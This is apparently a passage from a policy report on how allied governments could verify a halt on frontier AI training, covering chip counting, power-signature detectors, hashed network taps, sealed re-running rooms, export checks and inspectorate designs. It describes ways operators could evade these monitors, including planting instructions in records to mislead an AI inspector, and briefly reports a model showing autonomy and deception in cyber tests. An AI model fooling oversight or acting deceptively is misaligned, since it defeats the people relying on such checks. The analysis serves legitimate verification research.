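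When Littrell added race to the analysis, countries with black majorities ranked significantly lower than expected, by 22 places. Littrell says this difference does not prove racism, and concedes that testing so many variables on 61 countries could be called "data torture". Littrell also worked at the central bank of the Bahamas, one of the small island countries that the reviewers seem to mark down. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) used much wider data in *No Country for Dirty Money?* and found that wealth and size explain most of the variation in countries' ratings.

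Membership in the reviewing body may matter more than friendship. None of the 19 places on the FATF's grey list in early 2021 was a member. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime researcher at the British institute RUSI, thinks members hesitate to list each other because "the tables will be turned", according to the Maltese business site BusinessNow.mt. Terman and Voeten looked for a similar effect at the UN and didn't find it. Governments that faced their own review in the same year were no gentler than usual, but this is a weak test because every government knows its turn will come eventually.

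The FATF has listed members since then, including Turkey and South Africa. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022), a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, reports her finding that at least 18 official American allies had appeared on the grey list. Bulgaria, an EU and NATO member, is still being monitored. In June 2026, more than two and a half years after Bulgaria promised reforms, the FATF judged that the country had substantially completed its action plan, but the FATF still wanted to send a team to check (FATF 2026).

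Morse's figure shows that being a US ally does not guarantee that a country stays off the list. It doesn't show that allies get equal treatment, because nobody knows how many of them would have been listed if the reviewers had ignored politics. Some of the allies, like Bulgaria, are also not FATF members, so they have no vote there. A halt coalition's inspectors would be judging countries that do have a vote in the coalition.

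### Why friends found it hard to protect each other

Morse attributes the listings to FATF procedure, which leaves members little room to intervene except on narrow technical points. A country that wants to protect an ally has to find a flaw in the assessment and persuade others that it matters. In 2020, Turkey was reportedly the only one of 39 members to support removing Pakistan from the grey list, according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, and Pakistan stayed on it.

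Nobody has to propose investigating an ally, either. Fracassi and colleagues explain that the FATF fixes the order of reviews at the start of each round, mostly according to when it last reviewed each country. Each country's turn comes about once every ten years, and countries make more than 85 per cent of their improvement in the three of those years that the review process takes. A halt coalition could also use a schedule that no government controls, but its inspections would have to be far more frequent and their dates secret.

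Private banks, not FATF members, impose most of the penalty for being listed. The FATF doesn't require banks to restrict business with most listed countries, but many do because of the risk. As Zerden explains, a listed country can't lobby the FATF to stop them. The penalty therefore depends less on allies' willingness to punish each other. A halt coalition might get a similar effect by requiring chipmakers, cloud companies and insurers to suspend business with a site as soon as the inspectorate published a finding against it. These companies would be less likely than banks to act voluntarily, since selling chips to a violator might be very profitable.

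Terman and Voeten think the patterns they found at the UN could also appear in other peer reviews, such as the one under the UN Convention against Corruption. The FATF's experience suggests that procedure can weaken those patterns, though the evidence is less precise. Terman and Voeten compared how friendly and unfriendly countries reviewed the same country at the UN, but nobody has made that comparison for FATF reviewers.

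### From criticism to hidden facts

Terman and Voeten note that UN reviews rarely expose new information about abuses. When France avoided the subject of torture in Tunisia, any other government could have raised it. But an inspector in an ally's data centre might be the only outsider who knew about a banned training run. If that inspector stayed silent, it would do more harm, and other members would be less likely to notice. Allies might therefore be more lenient in a halt than they are at the UN.

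There are also reasons to expect less leniency from chip inspectors. A diplomat can choose how harshly to criticise an ally, but an inspector who counts 900 chips where the register lists 1,000 has to report the number or lie. If FATF reviewers did favour the United States and its friends, they did so when judging effectiveness. They still gave those countries poor marks for their laws, where detailed standards left less room for judgement. A coalition would therefore be wise to ask its inspectors for counts and measurements, and let someone else judge whether members have complied.

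Fracassi and colleagues come closest to showing that peer review can uncover hidden facts. Using the fixed schedule of FATF reviews as a natural experiment, they found that detected money-laundering cases rose by 31 per cent after a review, compared with countries that had not had one. National authorities discovered these cases, not the visiting assessors. The review gave the authorities a reason to look harder at their own banks and criminals. That would help if a company were cheating on a halt, but not much if the government itself were running the secret programme.

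To apply the UN figures roughly to inspection, suppose each recommendation that a friend softens by one grade corresponds to one finding that a friendly inspector keeps quiet. An inspector one standard deviation closer than average would then report 87 per cent of what it found. In the earlier worked example, the chance that a member cleared by a friend was cheating would fall from 6 per cent to about 3 per cent, much the same as if a rival had cleared it. The 87 per cent is also well above the 63 per cent that a friend with better access needed to report to match a rival.

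A close ally and a bitter rival, however, might be three standard deviations apart. By the same reasoning, the ally would then report only 61 per cent of what it found, just short of what it would need to match the rival. This figure probably overstates the ally's leniency, because part of the gap comes from rivals who criticise too much. The UN evidence gives no strong reason to expect that allies would routinely suppress half of what they found.

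The same average of 0.04 could come from allies who are slightly milder than other reviewers about everything, or from allies who are normally strict with almost everyone but silent about one or two valued partners. The United States was closer to the second kind when it stopped pressing Israel over Dimona while promoting nuclear inspections elsewhere. A halt coalition could survive slight leniency from all its inspectors, but a single protected member with enough chips could break the halt. The coalition would need to track which countries' inspectors reported problems in which other countries, and send a different team wherever the reports were suspiciously clean.

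## Checking an ally's computer use without seeing its secrets

Most technical methods for checking a data centre produce counts or measurements, which leave an inspector less room for leniency than judgements do. Engineers designed nearly all of these methods for rivals to use on each other. Allies could use simpler versions, at least at some sites.

Suppose a member of a halt coalition has a declared site with 10,000 H100 chips and says they only run existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of evidence that its partners could use to check this claim: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer should be enough, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Whistleblowing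 and interviews could start almost at once, but they only work if someone who knows about a violation reveals it or lies unconvincingly. The chip features, taps and sensors don't have that weakness, but operators could probably get around all three until engineers have done much more development and testing.

### Counting the chips and keeping them there

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a government let them in, because counting needs no new technology. Under the simplest plan in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), they visit a data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave.

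Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of opening every server. If the operator had replaced 100 of the 10,000 chips with dummies, checking the serial numbers of 300 chips at random would expose at least one dummy about 95 per cent of the time. In general, *n* random checks find at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of faulty items.

Inspectors who count the chips learn how much computing power the member has, and they see the building's layout and guards during the visit. Neither is likely to be much of a secret from an ally that has seen the sales records. The bigger weakness is that counting misses chips that never reached the site. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to track chips from the factory onwards, which they think is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres.

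Chips could also report their location. Servers at known places would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres from the server. This needs no visit and reveals only a rough location. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and an operator who extracted the key could have another machine reply in the chip's place. Today's chips probably don't protect their keys well enough to stop a determined government.

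### Reading the power supply

Cloud companies already record much of what an inspector would want to know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the types of chip a customer uses, how long they run, and how much power and network capacity they consume. A dishonest operator could falsify these records, so inspectors would want their own meters.

Training repeats a cycle that ends with an update to the model's weights, and this cycle leaves a pattern in the electric current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used labelled examples to build software that recognises the pattern. It distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families absent from those examples. When they disguised a light form of training by mixing it with other work, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per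 cent. A second test, which looked for each individual update, raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested software that detects AI training without having been given examples of it. An inspector using this method doesn't have to guess how operators will cheat. The software learned what permitted work looked like on one Nvidia H200 chip, using a sensor clamped around the chip's power cable, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training. These included five kinds of disguise, such as irregular timing, a lower power limit and running the training alongside permitted work. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Some bursts lasted only about five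 seconds.

The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A real training run on that scale would trigger alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate clusters. Nobody has tested how well that works. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the software against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool it.

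The recording of permitted work is the system's weakest point. If inspectors forget to record the chip while it is idle, the system raises an alarm whenever the chip is idle, and they soon notice their mistake. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can do more damage, because the system uses part of the recording to decide how unusual a sample must be before it raises an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of that part, the system could no longer detect one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms and still passed a test with undisguised training, so the inspectors would have had no warning.

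Power readings reveal less than code or data would, but they show when a site is busy. A company might not mind inspectors knowing that, but an intelligence agency might if its computers were busiest just before a military operation.

### Recording traffic without reading it

A data centre's network carries customers' questions, the models' answers and sometimes the models themselves. Inspectors could learn a lot from this traffic, but few operators would let them read it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes recording the traffic in a form that inspectors can't read.

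A network tap would copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and turn it into hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. If inspectors later asked to check part of the record, the operator couldn't substitute a cleaned-up version, because its hash wouldn't match.

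The operator also must be sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets. In Cankaya's design, the operator gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes. The operator's own equipment then retransmits them, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. The inspectors get a copy of the retransmission to check that nobody has altered it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for this job. Other researchers, including Harack and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), have described network-level monitoring.

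Ordinary taps are a mature product. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. But a version that two governments could rely on still needs work. Nobody has yet built the filter for hidden messages as fixed circuits, which would leave no software to hack, and researchers don't know exactly what mix of traffic flows in and out of an AI data centre.

An operator could try to get data past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not stop them. At one kilobit a second, a fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters stored at eight bits each, would take two and a half years to send. A page of text would take less than half a minute. The limit would stop an operator from smuggling out a newly trained model, but not from using a hidden model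 to answer questions.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder measure that reveals even less. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Dividing a site this way would require only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. Each group could still train a model alone, but under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 128 H100s would need about three months to reach 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have time to interrupt a banned run. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken this protection.

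### Re-running a sample in a sealed room

Hashes prove that the operator hasn't changed its records, but not that the records describe lawful work. To check that, someone has to repeat some of the work and compare the results. In Cankaya's plan, this happens in a sealed room inside the data centre. The room could be as small as three racks of servers.

The operator keeps a log of which jobs produced which traffic. Inspectors choose hashes at random and send them into the room over a one-way link. The operator then supplies the data behind them, along with the model and settings it says it used. At least three separate groups of computers repeat the job, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. If every group's results show that the work matches the log and breaks no rule, the room sends out a pass. If the results show a violation, the room can send out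 just the hashes of the suspicious data. The model, the code and customers' questions never leave the building.

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya says the operator can solve this by recording the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how the job was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Most of these details rarely change.

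Sampling requires relatively few checks. If 3,000 random records all pass, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed for a given percentage doesn't grow with the size of the site, but a coalition would care about the absolute amount of hidden computing. At the site with 10,000 chips, 0.1 per cent is equivalent to ten chips, which would take more than three years to complete a banned run. At a site with 100,000 chips, it is equivalent to 100 chips, which would take four months. Inspectors would need about 30,000 checks there to bring the limit back down to ten chips.

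These checks all assume that every job leaves a record, but an operator could run a banned job without logging it. Scher and Thiergart propose adding up the hours of computing that inspectors have confirmed and checking whether enough hours are left over for a violation. Inspectors could also fill the memory of a group of chips with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If the chips return the right data fast enough, their memory has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks, and the chips could do no useful work during the check.

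If the coalition also restricts what existing models may work on, the checks in the room have to cover the content of the work. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors that read the records and return a short verdict. Researchers have built one from Anthropic's Claude that uses readings such as power, memory use and temperature to tell whether chips are training a model. Deciding whether a conversation amounts to banned AI research is much harder, and an operator could hide instructions in the records to mislead the AI inspector.

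Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the sealed room, so that inspectors would not have to handle an operator's secrets at all. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But older proof systems are slow. Cankaya cites one that took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a medium-sized model over about 1,500 words of text. A proof that a chip produced one answer also doesn't show what else the chip did that day.

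Some checks will fail by accident, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Cankaya worries that a cheater could pass off real violations as such faults, and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. Allies would need that agreement even more than rivals, since they would be more inclined to believe a friend who said a machine had broken.

### What an ally can offer instead of new devices

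Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector who can walk around a data centre doesn't need a chip that reports its own location. Their argument is about international agreements in general, but it should apply best to allies, who have less to fear from each other's inspectors. Nobody seems to have worked out, step by step, how being allies would change these checks, so the suggestions below are inferences from how each method works.

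| Check | What an ally could offer | What it might still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Frequent visits at short notice, and full sales records | Plans of the building's security |
| Power | A supervised recording of permitted work | Live readings from an intelligence site |
| Network traffic | Standard taps that both sides watch technicians install | Taps on links that carry another country's secrets |
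| Re-running work | A computing centre that both sides already trust | Unreleased models and training code |

The supervised recording would be especially valuable because Kimpson's detector failed when an operator slipped training into the recording of permitted work. Inspectors could prevent this by choosing the software themselves and watching it run, but they would need temporary control of the chips. An ally might agree to that for an afternoon, though a rival would be reluctant to allow it.

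Allies would also find it easier than rivals to agree on which computers to trust. Allies that already exchange secret material could use computers that one of them had approved, with staff whose security clearances the others accepted, and skip much of the cross-checking in Cankaya's sealed room. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that two rivals both trust "a tall order", and Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that rival states could both rely on. Researchers have spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides can trust for nuclear inspections, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

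However, members of a coalition of middle powers might trust each other more than they trust the hardware. If the United States opposed the halt, a German operator might worry more about a hidden function in the American-designed chips that Japanese inspectors used to re-run its work than about the inspectors themselves. The operator would then want the full set of separate machines after all.

A recording that British inspectors had supervised in Canada would give an outside auditor from China little assurance. Hashes would be more useful because the auditor could sample years of old records. Members could therefore start with simple visits, but install taps early and keep the data used to make the hashes.

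### Sites that stay secret from friends

An intelligence agency's data centre would be the hardest place to inspect. The agency may hold material from a third country that forbids sharing it, and the pattern of its computer use could reveal whom it is watching. Giving the inspectors security clearances wouldn't solve this, since even the Five Eyes partners keep some areas closed to each other's liaison officers.

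Dividing the chips into groups of 128, with only slow links between groups, looks like the best starting point for managed access at such a site. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but not the code, data or traffic. They could return every month and watch the agency's own staff wipe the chips' memory. No group would have time to finish a banned run between visits, unless the agency saved its progress to disk and reloaded it after the wipe. To prevent that, inspectors would also have to wipe or replace the disks, or search everything that went in and out. An agency that uses its chips to train large models of its own could not accept these limits, but a halt would forbid much of that training anyway.

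Commercial secrets need different treatment. A company usually objects to an ally's inspectors seeing an unreleased model or its training code, but not to their knowing that its computers are busy. The sealed room suits this problem well because inspectors get an answer without seeing the material. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it lets a host allow more checking without exposing more.

The room would then become a target. Cankaya says that leaking even a few bits could matter there, because the machines inside handle complete models and customers' data. A dishonest machine could also deliberately disagree with the other two, and each disagreement would reveal one yes-or-no fact about the protected data to the outside world. Cankaya's remedy is to fix in advance how many such faults either side will tolerate. Although a friendly inspector might not want to exploit this leak, a hostile intelligence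 service that had broken into the ally's equipment would.

### Trials so far

Development has moved from written proposals to small experiments. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wiping, and it hosted the chip that Kimpson tested.

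A planned trial in Europe is meant to test whether such equipment survives an attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to fit monitoring devices to two servers, containing 16 H100s in total, at an unnamed government-funded research institute. The servers will continue their normal work. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded.

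Lucid will build the system and the institute will try to break it. The institute chooses its attacks without showing them to Lucid first, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Planned attacks include faking power readings, forging the chips' identity and smuggling data through the network. The project runs for 18 months. Its targets are to:

- estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent;
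- notice if anyone moves the chips without permission;
- detect network traffic above an agreed limit;
- fix every serious security flaw that the attackers find.

Lucid has announced targets but no results, and it has a commercial interest in the technology. Still, it says openly that nobody knows how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is not good enough for a treaty. Even if the system met its 10 per cent target, its estimate for a site with 10,000 H100s could miss the work of 1,000 chips, enough to complete a banned training run in 12 days. Power readings of that accuracy could support other evidence but couldn't replace it.

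According to Amodo's scorecard of the field, which Lucid summarises, the mathematical methods have made good progress, but most of the work needed to turn them into a working system has not. Efforts to secure the machines that re-run work, prove that taps are correctly installed, and provide physical security are all behind schedule, and nobody had begun testing a re-running system by attacking it. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to build shared test sites and one fully verifiable data centre.

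A halt that began now would have to do without most of these tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would later allow the data centres to switch back on. That seems right for rivals, but allies might keep more of their chips running from the start, because they could put inspectors inside the buildings while engineers finished the tools.

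### Britain and Norway rehearse

Allies have tested inspection methods meant for rivals before. In 2007 Britain and Norway, both NATO members, began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could check that a nuclear-armed one was dismantling a warhead. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norway played Torland, an imaginary nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's plutonium. In 2010 they held a second exercise in Britain, with Norwegians as the inspectors.

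The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier, a device that measures radiation from a closed container but shows the inspectors only a red or green light. It does the same job as Cankaya's sealed room. Cankaya mentions earlier nuclear devices of this kind, such as CIVET, which used simple hardware that both sides could inspect and gave only a pass or fail result.

In the exercises, inspectors could follow a container from room to room and be fairly sure that nobody had switched it. But they could not prove that the object inside had been a genuine warhead to begin with, and better seals could not fix that. Checks on AI computing have a similar problem. Kimpson's detector can compare today's work with a recording of permitted work, but someone has to make sure that the recording really shows permitted work.

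Swapping roles in an exercise would be useful for a halt coalition too. A government that usually worries about protecting its own data centres would learn how little an inspector can see, and one that wants strict inspections would learn what it is like to be inspected. An exercise also lets inspectors report a failure without accusing anyone. Allies may be too polite to attack each other's systems properly, but letting the attackers choose their methods in secret, as in the Lucid trial, would help.

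### When small sites become dangerous

Better algorithms would gradually make these checks harder to apply. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the time needed to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today would shrink as follows.

| H100 chips | At the start | After one year | After two years |
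|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 days | 31 hours |
| 128 | 3 months | 1 month | 10 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 months | 11 weeks |

Monthly visits to the groups of 128 chips would give reasonable protection at first, but hardly any after a year. Inspectors could visit more often or make the groups smaller, but either would cost the operator more. The sampling in the sealed room would also have to become stricter, because an amount of hidden computing that was harmless at the start might be enough for a dangerous model two years later.

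A halt might slow this down if it banned research into better algorithms, but not if it only stopped training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that unused improvements would then pile up, which could lead to a sudden burst of progress when training resumed, and that China or someone else could steal them. Lifland wants auditors to check how much of a company's computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, so that a limit on research can be enforced. This requires more disclosure than proving that nobody is training a large model, because how a company divides its computing between projects is itself a commercial secret.

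Scher and Thiergart expect a violator to spread a large run over several smaller sites, so they think inspectors may need to cover sites that couldn't break the rules alone. The most secure methods work poorly for small sites. Cankaya's sealed room might take up three racks, while 16 H100s fit in two servers, so the inspection equipment would be bigger than the hardware being inspected. Several small sites could share one room, but they would then have to send their secrets out of the building.

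The alternative is to have fewer small sites. The MIRI draft already requires any cluster above 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, and a coalition could go further by making universities, hospitals and small firms move their chips into a few large, shared data centres. Allies could even put these in each other's countries. Otherwise, the demand for inspectors would grow quickly as small sites became worth checking. At Euratom's ratio of one inspector for every five sites, a coalition would need 15 inspectors for 75 large sites, but 300 if it also had to check 1,425 small ones. That is more than the IAEA regularly has in the field worldwide.

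## What allied governments already check, and who could inspect a coalition

No government employs inspectors to check that an ally has stopped training AI. In the nearest existing practice, US Commerce Department officials visit foreign buyers of sensitive goods, including advanced chips, to check what happened to the goods. Britain also tests American companies' AI models. A halt coalition could build on both practices, although neither is mutual.

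### American officers and exported chips

The department made 1,840 of these visits, called end-use checks, in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. Analysts in the United States pick a risky shipment from trade records, licences and intelligence reports, then notify the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges a visit with the embassy's help, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation.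 "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company restricted access or had disappeared. A buyer rated unfavourable or unverified goes on a watch list, which makes future purchases harder.

The legal basis is American export law, mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law gives officers no power to enter a building in another country, so they depend on the buyer and the host government to let them in. It also gives other governments no right to look for chips in American data centres.

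Whether the officers are let in has little to do with friendship between countries. A June 2026 report by the same auditors, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts*, found that the bureau had approved 642 checks in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. Chinese companies admit American officials because they want to keep buying American goods. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips would have the same leverage over its members, whether or not they were friends.

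The 642 checks covered very little of the trade, about one in every 14,600 of some 9.3 million exports, though most exports are harmless and analysts choose the ones that worry them. Follow-up was poor. Officers never carried out 23 of the checks, and another 76 stayed open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, analysts failed to put a buyer with a bad rating on the watch list. Managers learned of these problems only when the auditors told them, partly because the bureau's software can't send reminders about overdue cases.

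The United States has good reason to be suspicious of Chinese buyers, so leniency towards a friend doesn't explain these lapses. Among allies, some inaction that looks like favouritism may also be ordinary neglect. A coalition would need software that flags every overdue visit and unanswered finding, if only to distinguish neglect from favouritism.

### Conditions on foreign data centres

Finding a chip in the right building doesn't show what it is being used for. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) let American officials look for misuse of the computers, as well as missing chips, during on-site reviews. The rule offered standing approval to trusted data centres in countries that needed a licence to buy advanced chips. Companies that applied had to agree to the reviews, list their current and potential customers, explain their security and report twice a year. Their governments also had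 to assure Washington that the technology would be safe.

This is the closest precedent for inspecting an ally's data centre during a halt. But Britain, Germany and Japan didn't need licences for these chips, so their data centres had no reason to apply. The United States designed its most intrusive checks for partners it trusted less, such as the Gulf states. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia "key military allies" and says they can buy advanced chips under strong security conditions.

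Washington has since begun to control remote use of chips. American regulators had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That changed on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must identify their customers and those customers' owners. The bureau also warns of import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

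A significant amount starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips. Sites that share work over a network count together, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips could complete a banned training run in about two weeks. A halt coalition would want a much lower threshold, but it could use the same customer records. The United States asks for similar records from China, its main rival, and approves some chip sales there only if the buyers screen their own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

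In early 2026, American officials considered a much wider system. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that they had drafted a rule giving Washington a say over whether, and on what conditions, other countries could build AI data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week later, though Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) gives no reason. The rule could have helped the United States police a halt abroad, but it would not have let anyone check the United States.

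### Testing another country's models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models made by American companies, including for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and Britain has no dedicated AI law that could compel them.

The institute has published unwelcome findings about an ally's companies. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in cyber tests, the institute said this was the first time that risks around autonomy and deception had appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report this in *Access is Not Safety* and warn that access to such models can be fragile. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national,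 and the department didn't lift the order until 1 July. On its face, such an order would also shut out a British government tester.

Governments also test models together. Ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. The ten countries, all plausible candidates for a coalition of allies, were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, describes the network in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The network's legal basis is a joint declaration and several memorandums of understanding. Under one of these, Britain and the United States planned to exchange staff and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This cooperation falls short of mutual inspection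 because the institutes examine a company's product together, and neither government opens anything of its own to the other.

Model tests would be of limited use in policing a halt, because they can't reveal a model that nobody has handed over. They could help show whether a company had secretly kept training a model it had declared. If a model suddenly did much better on the same private tests, inspectors would have a reason to ask for its training records.

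### When one member owns most of the computers

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Europe has roughly a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States, and they expect a large gap to last until at least 2030. In a coalition of the two, the United States would therefore hold about 91 per cent of the compute. If Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together added as much as Europe, the American share would still be 83 per cent.

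A small error in measuring American compute could matter more than outright cheating elsewhere. Lucid Computing's trial aims to estimate computing from power readings to within 10 per cent. An error of that size across all American data centres would equal all the AI compute in Europe. Making the same number of visits to every member would put most of the inspectors in the wrong places.

If inspections were allocated in proportion to compute instead, ten out of every 11 would be in the United States. If nobody could inspect their own country, Europeans would have to conduct those ten and Americans the other one. Europe would have trouble finding enough inspectors, since the United States has far more of the people who know how to train advanced models. Washington would also be hard to persuade, because critics there would see hundreds of foreign visits to American companies in return for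 a few dozen American visits abroad.

The other members would have some bargaining power. Belfield lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States as the makers of the most advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them. If the first four agreed in advance to stop deliveries to any member after a finding against it, the United States would have more to lose by refusing inspectors. But it could retaliate by cutting off the models, chip designs and military protection they need.

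A coalition of middle powers without the United States could divide inspections more evenly, but most of the computers worth inspecting would be outside it.

Members might also split one training run among themselves. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want European countries to pool their data centres to build advanced models, and say newer techniques increasingly allow sites in different countries to train a model together, although nobody has shown this at the largest scale. In a halt, the same techniques would let four sites in four countries each do a quarter of a banned run. An inspector who saw only one site might mistake its share for a smaller job. The inspectors would have to combine their records to notice the full run, which is difficult if each reports to a different government.

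### Three ways to organise the inspectors

The case histories suggest three designs. The table compares how they would probably work in a halt coalition.

| | State-on-state inspection | Cross-inspection under a small secretariat | Common inspectorate with an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever each pair of governments agrees | The same written rules for every member | A direct right of entry, with the auditor limited to agreed places |
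| Secrecy | The inspecting government learns what its officials see | Inspectors on loan take what they know back to their jobs | Permanent staff keep the details inside the inspectorate |
| Who may order a visit | Any member government | The secretariat | The chief inspector |
| Who decides on a breach | Each government for itself | The member governments together | A court or council, using the inspectorate's evidence |
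| What outsiders will believe | Accusations more than clearances | A little more, if the inspectors come from a known competitor | The most, if the auditor can check the evidence independently |

State-on-state inspection would be the quickest to set up. American officers already work in embassies around the world, and other members could post a few of their own. Governments that are used to exchanging secrets might also give each other wider access than they would give a new international body. But the inspecting government controls everything that happens after the visit. In the Chinese cases, outsiders know about the 23 missing checks because American law provides for an inspector general who can audit the bureau and publish the results. Many governments have no equivalent, and an ally could drop a finding without anyone else learning of it.

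A small secretariat would make that harder, because it would choose the sites and receive the reports. It could also send the people with the strongest motive to find a violation. ABACC shows that such a body can start quickly with borrowed staff. But member governments would still decide together whether one of them had broken the rules, and ten members would have many chances to trade favours. The inspectors would also be a bigger security risk than ABACC's, since some would return to jobs at a competitor of the company they had inspected.

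A common inspectorate deals best with these two problems. Its staff would have careers inside the organisation, and its chief could order a visit without asking a government that might want to protect an ally. It would also be the slowest to create and the most demanding to join. A government that joined would give foreign officials a permanent right of entry, and an outside auditor might include Chinese inspectors. The members would have to agree on that auditor while still unsure whether China would offer anything in return.

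The best choice of inspector depends on whether the United States is a member. A coalition of middle powers could start by having members inspect one another, since none would be large enough to ignore the others, and its secretariat could hire permanent staff later. If the United States joined, a common inspectorate seems worth the time it would take to build. An international official with a fixed term and a legal duty to report could order a visit to the United States, or report a violation there, more safely than a government that depended on Washington. Until the inspectorate was ready, members could inspect one another, provided that every report went to all of them.

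### What published proposals would add

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organisation for AI rather than giving the IAEA extra duties. Its main layer would be continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that operators volunteered. In a second layer, inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the monitoring detected something unusual or a member asked. In a third, sufficiently suspicious computing patterns would automatically trigger challenge inspections.

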